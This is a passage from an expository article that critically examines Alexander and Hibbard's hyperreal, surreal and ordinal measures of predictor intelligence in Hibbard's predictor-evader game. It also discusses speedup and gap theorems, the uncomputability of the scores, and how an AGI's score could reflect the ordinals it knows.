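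Ordinary learning implies the new kind, which is a much weaker condition. For example, an evader might alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever against two predictors, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. Each predictor is wrong every other round. But the first is right in exactly the rounds where the second is wrong, so the ultrafilter contains one predictor's set of correct rounds, and that predictor learns the evader in the new sense. In the same way, one of these two predictors learns any evader that plays a fixed sequence, even though both ignore the evader's moves.

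The scale still gives no single score, because the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have no least upper bound among the hyperreals. They have upper bounds, such as [n], but if b is an upper bound then so is b − 1.

Alexander and Hibbard credit the hyperreal taxonomy with "perfect granularity", and they call Big-O slightly coarser because it ignores constant factors. The hyperreal labels are perfectly fine-grained, since [n²] and [100n²] are different numbers, but the paper also doesn't check whether the corresponding classes of predictors differ. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a Turing machine can run faster by any constant factor if it packs several tape symbols into one symbol of a larger alphabet. For machines with at least two tapes, a runtime of t(n) can be reduced to t(n)/c + 2n + 3 for any c.

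Suppose a predictor passes the threshold [n²] and an evader takes fewer than 100n² steps on a winning set of n. With c = 200, a sped-up copy of the evader takes fewer than n²/2 + 2n + 3 steps on that set, which is below n² from n = 6 on. The predictor learns the copy, and so also learns the original, which plays the same digits. The thresholds [n²] and [100n²] therefore admit the same predictors. The argument works for any threshold that outgrows every multiple of n. But it depends on the machine model. Evaders that must all share one alphabet cannot use the packing trick, and the 2021 paper does not fix the alphabet or the number of tapes.

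A second collapse does not depend on such details. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently discovered enormous gaps between possible runtimes. For each n, look at n + 1 ranges of numbers: above n and up to 2ⁿ, above 2ⁿ and up to 2^(2ⁿ), and so on. On histories of length n, the first n machines have at most n different runtimes, so at least one range contains none of them. Let f(n) be the lower end of the first such range, which a program can find by running the machines. Every evader appears in the list of machines, and from that n on its runtime is either at most f(n) or more than 2^f(n). The thresholds [f + 1] and [2^f] therefore admit the same evaders, although the second is exponentially larger. Such an f is contrived, and nothing like this happens around n² or 2ⁿ, but it rules out perfect granularity on any machine model.

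### Surreal scores

To get a single score, Alexander and Hibbard move to John Conway's *surreal numbers*, which contain all the real numbers and all the ordinals. *Surreal numbers as hyperseries* (2023) gives √ω and 1/ω as examples. Conway built every number from two sets of earlier numbers, L and R, with every member of L below every member of R. The new number, {L|R}, lies between the two sets. Many numbers may fit, and *Surreal numbers, exponentiation and derivations* (2020) states that {L|R} is the simplest of them, meaning the one with the earliest "birthday", or stage of construction.

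At the start no numbers exist, so both sets are empty and {|} is 0. The next stage gives {0|} = 1 and {|0} = −1, and the one after that gives {1|} = 2 and {0|1} = 1/2, along with their negatives. After all the finite stages, {0, 1, 2, ...|} gives ω, and {0|1, 1/2, 1/4, ...} gives the infinitesimal 1/ω.

*Numbers and numerosities* (2025) notes that every hyperreal system can be embedded in the surreals with its order and arithmetic intact. Many such embeddings exist, and none is standard. Alexander and Hibbard choose one and let L be the set of surreal counterparts of all the hyperreal thresholds that a predictor passes. The predictor's surreal measure is {L|}, the simplest surreal number greater than every member of L. No predictor learns every evader, so none passes every threshold, and the measure does not need the value ∞.

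They also list perfect granularity among this measure's advantages. But a surreal number with an empty right side is always an ordinal, which defeats the claim, though the paper does not mention this. *An Introduction to Conway's Games and Numbers*, by Schleicher and Stoll, defines an ordinal as a number that can be written with nothing on the right and only ordinals on the left. Here the members of the left set L need not be ordinals, but the number they form is still one. A number with birthday β is never larger than the ordinal β. Let α be the least ordinal above everything in L. Any number with an earlier birthday β is at most β, and β is not above everything in L, so neither is the number. The simplest number above L is therefore α. For example, {1/2|} is 1, not some number just above 1/2.

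Suppose the embedding sends [n] to ω. It then sends [n^1.5] to ω^1.5, the positive number whose square is ω³. This is larger than ω·k for every finite k, and ω² is the smallest ordinal above all of those. A predictor whose highest threshold is n^1.5 therefore scores ω², as does one whose highest threshold is any other power of n strictly between 1 and 2. The slow-growing measure, which needs no ultrafilter, also gives ω² to a predictor that learns every evader up to n^1.5 and fails on one that takes fewer than n² steps.

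Another embedding, which sends [n] to ω^10, separates these two cases because the thresholds become ω^15 and ω^16. But no embedding separates all predictors with different thresholds. For example, a series of predictors could have n², n^(3/2), n^(4/3), n^(5/4) and so on as their highest thresholds. If each had a different score, the scores would form an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. So from some point on, all these predictors get the same score.

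### The scales side by side

In their list of pros and cons, Alexander and Hibbard praise Hibbard's original measure for being concrete and using familiar numbers, but object that one extra point is a poor indication of how much harder the newly learned evaders are. They consider ordinal scores more meaningful, because a larger gap between two scores reflects a larger difference in intelligence. The original and ordinal measures both give ∞ to every predictor past a certain strength, a defect that the Big-O, hyperreal and surreal scales avoid. The only drawback they list for Big-O is that its classes are not numbers. Hyperreal scores are numbers, but they depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify.

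| Scale | Values | Result | What it cannot distinguish | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hibbard | natural numbers, ∞ | one score | predictors that pass every primitive recursive level | order of the function list |
| Slow-growing | ordinals up to ε₀, ∞ | one score | cut-offs at n^1.5 and n^1.6; predictors that pass level ε₀ | fundamental sequences |
| Fast-growing | ordinals up to ε₀, ∞ | one score | cut-offs at n² and 2ⁿ; predictors that pass level ε₀ | fundamental sequences |
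| Big-O | sets of functions | classes | constant factors | none beyond the machine model |
| Big-Θ | sets of functions | classes | same as Big-O if a machine can count out f | none beyond the machine model |
| Hyperreal | hyperreal numbers | classes | constant factors, if machines allow speed-up; thresholds within a runtime gap | free ultrafilter |
| Surreal | in effect, ordinals | one score | cut-offs with no ordinal between them | free ultrafilter and embedding |

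## What a score says about intelligence

All these measures apply to programs that play one particular game. To extend them to general agents, Alexander and Hibbard imagine an AGI that understands orders in everyday language and tries to obey them. Someone orders it to act as the predictor and from then on blocks all its input except the evader's digits. Its guesses define a predictor in the formal sense, whose score becomes the AGI's score. The AGI's observations before the order can affect how it plays, so strictly speaking the score belongs to the AGI at one moment.

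Alexander and Hibbard say that the measure captures intelligence only approximately, since an AGI might be poor at predicting sequences but very good at other things, or the reverse. They write that one could just as well order the AGI to play chess and use its Elo rating. They find the prediction game more interesting partly because prediction in general seems closely connected with intelligence, and the game is an elegant example of it. Ability at the game also has no upper limit because, they say, for any predictor p one can easily produce another that learns every evader p learns and at least one more.

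### Is there always a better predictor?

The claim about the upper limit is right for evaders that ignore the guesses. Legg's proof uses a sequence z whose every digit is the opposite of p's guess. The improved predictor guesses the next digit of z as long as the evader's digits match z. After the first mismatch, it makes the same guesses as p. It therefore learns z, which p does not. Any other sequence eventually differs from z, and from then on the two predictors make the same guesses.

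The claim is false for evaders that react to guesses, as the following argument, which is not in the paper, shows. For any predictor q that differs from p, there is a shortest history of evader digits after which the two guess differently. Consider an evader that opens with exactly those digits. Both predictors make the same guesses during the opening, but the next guess shows which one is playing. If it is p, the evader computes p's guess in every later round and plays the same digit, so p always wins from then on. If it is q, the evader computes q's guess and plays the opposite digit. So p learns this evader and q does not.

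For example, let p always guess 0, and let q guess 0 first and then repeat the evader's last digit. One would normally call q the better player, since it learns every sequence that settles on a single digit, while p learns only those that settle on 0. But an evader can play 1, then 0, and then base its later digits on the player's round 2 guess. If the guess was 0, as p's is, the evader plays 0 forever, so p is right from round 2 on. If the guess was 1, as q's is, the evader keeps alternating, so q is always one digit behind and loses every round.

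Since this works for any two predictors that differ, no predictor learns everything that another learns and more. A weaker version of the claim is still true. Every predictor fails to learn some evader, and the simulating predictor with a large enough time budget learns all evaders up to that evader's runtime. There is no limit to the runtime classes that predictors can learn in full. But a higher score means only that a predictor learns every evader in a larger class, and the predictor may still fail against evaders that a lower-scoring one learns.

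Program length would not work in place of runtime here. Zhu and Kinzel state in *Anti-Predictable Sequences* that if a predictor does better than random on one sequence, it does worse than random by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. Using runtime removes this trade-off, because a sequence that defeats a simulating predictor must take longer to compute than the sequences in the class that the predictor successfully predicts.

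### Time and memory set the ceiling

The evader that simulates a predictor and plays the opposite needs little more time than the predictor. If it has won every round, its own past digits are the predictor's guesses with 0 and 1 swapped. So it swaps the 0s and 1s in its input to recover those digits, runs the predictor once on them and plays the opposite of the predictor's next guess. After n rounds, this takes one run of the predictor plus slightly more than 2n steps. A predictor therefore fails at any level whose yardstick majorizes that total.

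The simulating predictor comes fairly close to this ceiling. With budget f(n), it has to run n machines on n + 1 histories, which takes about n²·f(n) simulated steps if it stores its earlier results. From level 2 up, the fast-growing scale is too coarse for the extra factor of n² to matter, so a predictor's runtime in effect determines the best score it can get. A long runtime doesn't guarantee a high score, since a program can idle for a very long time and then guess 0.

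In 2011 Hibbard called the amount of computing resources "one important component" of an agent's intelligence. Ben Goertzel had proposed a measure that corrects for the computing resources an agent uses. Hibbard found the idea interesting but also saw a use for measuring what an agent can do regardless of how much computing it needs.

Fixing a predictor's memory lowers its maximum possible score much further. A predictor with fixed memory, like any physical computer, has only finitely many internal states, so an evader can contain its whole transition table. The evader reads the guesses once, oldest first, keeps track of the predictor's state and takes only a few more than n steps to answer. On Hibbard's suggested list, the yardstick for level 102 is 2n once n passes 50, so the evader is fast enough to make the predictor fail at that level, and the predictor's score is at most 101 however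 large its memory.

A program that repeats the evader's last digit scores 101. Every evader on level 101 eventually takes fewer than n steps, too few to read to the end of a long history. It therefore settles on one digit forever, and the repeating program learns it. An AGI on fixed hardware therefore cannot score higher than this program. It scores at most ω plus a small number on the slow-growing scale, and 0 on the fast-growing scale. So the step from AGIs to predictors is informative only for an AGI whose memory can grow without limit.

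Physics also limits which evaders can run. In 2008 Hibbard cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Since 2ⁿ exceeds this number for every n above 400, a predictor that learns all evaders with runtimes below 2ⁿ would learn any evader that our universe could have run. Level 2 of the fast-growing scale, whose yardstick is n·2ⁿ, already covers these evaders, so by this estimate the levels from 3 to ε₀ add only evaders that our universe could not have run.

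### The arms race

Hibbard connected the game with computing resources before he proposed any measure. His 2008 theorem covers evaders as well as the simulating predictor. For any computable increasing function f, some evader wins every round from some point on against any predictor whose runtime eventually stays below f. This evader simulates possible predictors and plays the opposite of the guess it expects. Whichever side has enough computing time to simulate all its possible opponents wins, so Hibbard called the game a computational resources arms race. A pseudo-random player, unlike a truly random one, loses to an opponent with enough time.

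The simulating method is far too slow to run, so Hibbard also tried simple programs that learn from lookup tables, with table size as the measure of resources. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) includes the code. Each player counts what followed each recent stretch of play. A round has four possible outcomes, so a full table for stretches of up to five rounds has 1,364 entries, and each player starts with about a fifth of that. In one version, a player finds the longest recent stretch for which it has counts and predicts that its opponent will do what it most often did after that stretch. In the other, each new digit from the opponent erases the counts for the opposite digit, so only the current streak matters.

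With the printed settings, the winner of each round gains eight entries and the loser gives up eight. Each player also moves at random about once in 100 rounds, and the tables grow by 1% every 100 rounds.

Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the table space and kept it. More frequent random moves prevented this by letting the loser recover, and Hibbard wrote in the code's comments that fast enough table growth also prevented it. He did not report how often each side won. The result fits his theorem, but the rules made it more likely, because giving the loser's table space to the winner turns a small lead into a larger one. Hibbard nevertheless suggested that such an arms race could help explain growing income inequality.

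*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) analyses a similar contest between a player that tries to copy and one that tries to differ. The players see only which rounds matched, not the digits, and the payoff is roughly the long-run share of rounds won. A player may also choose its program at random, with any probabilities.

Brand and Dowe prove that no equilibrium exists if all programs must halt, as in Hibbard's game. Whatever probabilities one side uses to choose its program, the other has a nearly perfect reply. In any list of the halting programs, the opponent's program has, say, a 99% chance of being among the first N, for some finite N. The copying player can store those N programs, follow the first and move on to the next after each error, so with 99% probability it makes only finitely many errors. The other player can do the same and play the opposite. Brand and Dowe compare the situation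 to a contest to name the highest number.

The outcome changes if programs may run forever and failing to halt counts as playing 0. A single predictor then loses only finitely many rounds against every opponent. It goes through all Turing machines in order, copying each one until it makes a wrong prediction. If the machine it is copying never halts, neither does the predictor, so both count as playing 0. The evader has no such strategy, because it would have to play 1 whenever its opponent's program runs forever, and no program can always detect that. Since one predictor beats every evader in this game, a hierarchy like Hibbard's would have a highest level.

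### No program can compute the score

In Proposition 9, Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can compute the original Hibbard measure of every predictor, or even decide which of two predictors has the higher score. They assume only that some evader can play 0 forever within a primitive recursive runtime, which any ordinary model of computation allows. They show that a program that could do either task could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given machine ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

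Let p₁ be the predictor that always guesses 1. It does not learn the evader that always plays 0, so its score is some finite number m. Let p be a predictor that scores more than m. Define a third predictor, p_M, that runs M for n steps after n rounds. If M has not halted by then, p_M guesses 1. Otherwise, it guesses what p would guess from the same evader digits. If M never halts, p_M makes the same guesses as p₁ and scores m. If M halts, the paper concludes that p_M "clearly" scores higher.

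That step needs an argument, because p_M guesses 1 in every round before M halts, where p might have guessed 0. An evader that reacts to guesses can therefore play differently against p_M than against p, and p's score covers only the games that p plays.

Changing p_M closes the gap. Once M has halted, the new p_M uses the simulating method with the time budget of level m + 1 and tests its suspects on the guesses it actually made, including the early 1s. The proof that the simulating predictor makes only finitely many errors still applies, because it does not depend on how the early guesses were chosen. So if M halts, p_M learns every evader on level m + 1 and scores higher than p₁.

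The same construction shows that predictors with different scores can play identically for longer than anyone could observe. If M halts after 10^100 steps, p_M has the higher score, but its guesses are identical to those of p₁ for the first 10^100 rounds. The simulating predictor can also take extremely long to learn, because the k-th machine becomes a candidate only in round k + 1, and k can be around 2^100 for a 100-bit program. At a billion rounds per second, reaching that round would take about 40 trillion years.

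The variations on Hibbard's measure are also uncomputable. Alexander and Hibbard do not determine how uncomputable they are, but they make two conjectures about the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how powerful an imaginary helper a program would need to solve them. The first concerns a version of Hibbard's measure that replaces the primitive recursive functions with all computable functions that always halt. They expect this version to rank strictly higher than the original, essentially because no program can list exactly the functions it uses. They also conjecture that the hyperreal taxonomy is harder than the original measure. The paper has drawn little published response, and both conjectures appear to be open.

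### Knowing large ordinals

Nobody can say in advance how an AGI would play as the predictor, but Alexander and Hibbard find one brute-force strategy plausible. The AGI goes through the computable functions that it knows to be total. For each function f, it assumes that the evader's runtime stays below f and predicts on that basis. If the evader turns out to differ from everything computable within that limit, the AGI moves on to the next function.

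Taken literally, this would mean the AGI never moves on, because any finite run of digits agrees with some fast program, such as one that stores those digits. But the AGI can combine the functions into a single time budget that eventually exceeds each of them. For example, the budget at n can be 1 more than the largest value at n among the first n functions on its list. If the AGI knows exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total, it scores at least ε₀ on that scale, because those functions include every level of the fast-growing hierarchy below ε₀.

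The AGI in this example cannot know that its combined budget is a total function. If it did, the budget would be on the list and would eventually have to exceed itself. To raise its score further, the AGI would have to recognise faster-growing functions as total. According to Alexander and Hibbard, the most natural way to do that is to know larger ordinals with their fundamental sequences and build the functions from them. On this view, the score reflects mathematical knowledge as well as computing time.

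This connects the prediction game with an earlier measure of Alexander's, which grades an idealised AGI by the ordinals it knows. He has also argued that the task of writing down large ordinals spans the whole range of intelligence. Alexander and Hibbard mention two precedents. In 1969 the mathematician I. J. Good considered contests in which a person tries to outdo a machine by stating a truth the machine cannot prove. Good observed that if someone adds that truth to the machine and the contest starts again, the winner in the long run is whoever can name the larger ordinal. Gregory Chaitin proposed naming ordinals as a goal for simulated evolution, in which "the larger the ordinal, the fitter the organism".

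The link between score and intelligence depends on how the AGI plays. Alexander and Hibbard give the elegance and simplicity of the brute-force strategy as reasons to expect an AGI to use it, but they admit that they do not know which strategy it would use. They also concede that someone might deliberately design an AGI that knows faster-growing functions than its ordinals supply, though they conjecture that this happens only by design. An AGI that looked for familiar patterns in the digits, as a person might, could know very large ordinals and still get a low score.
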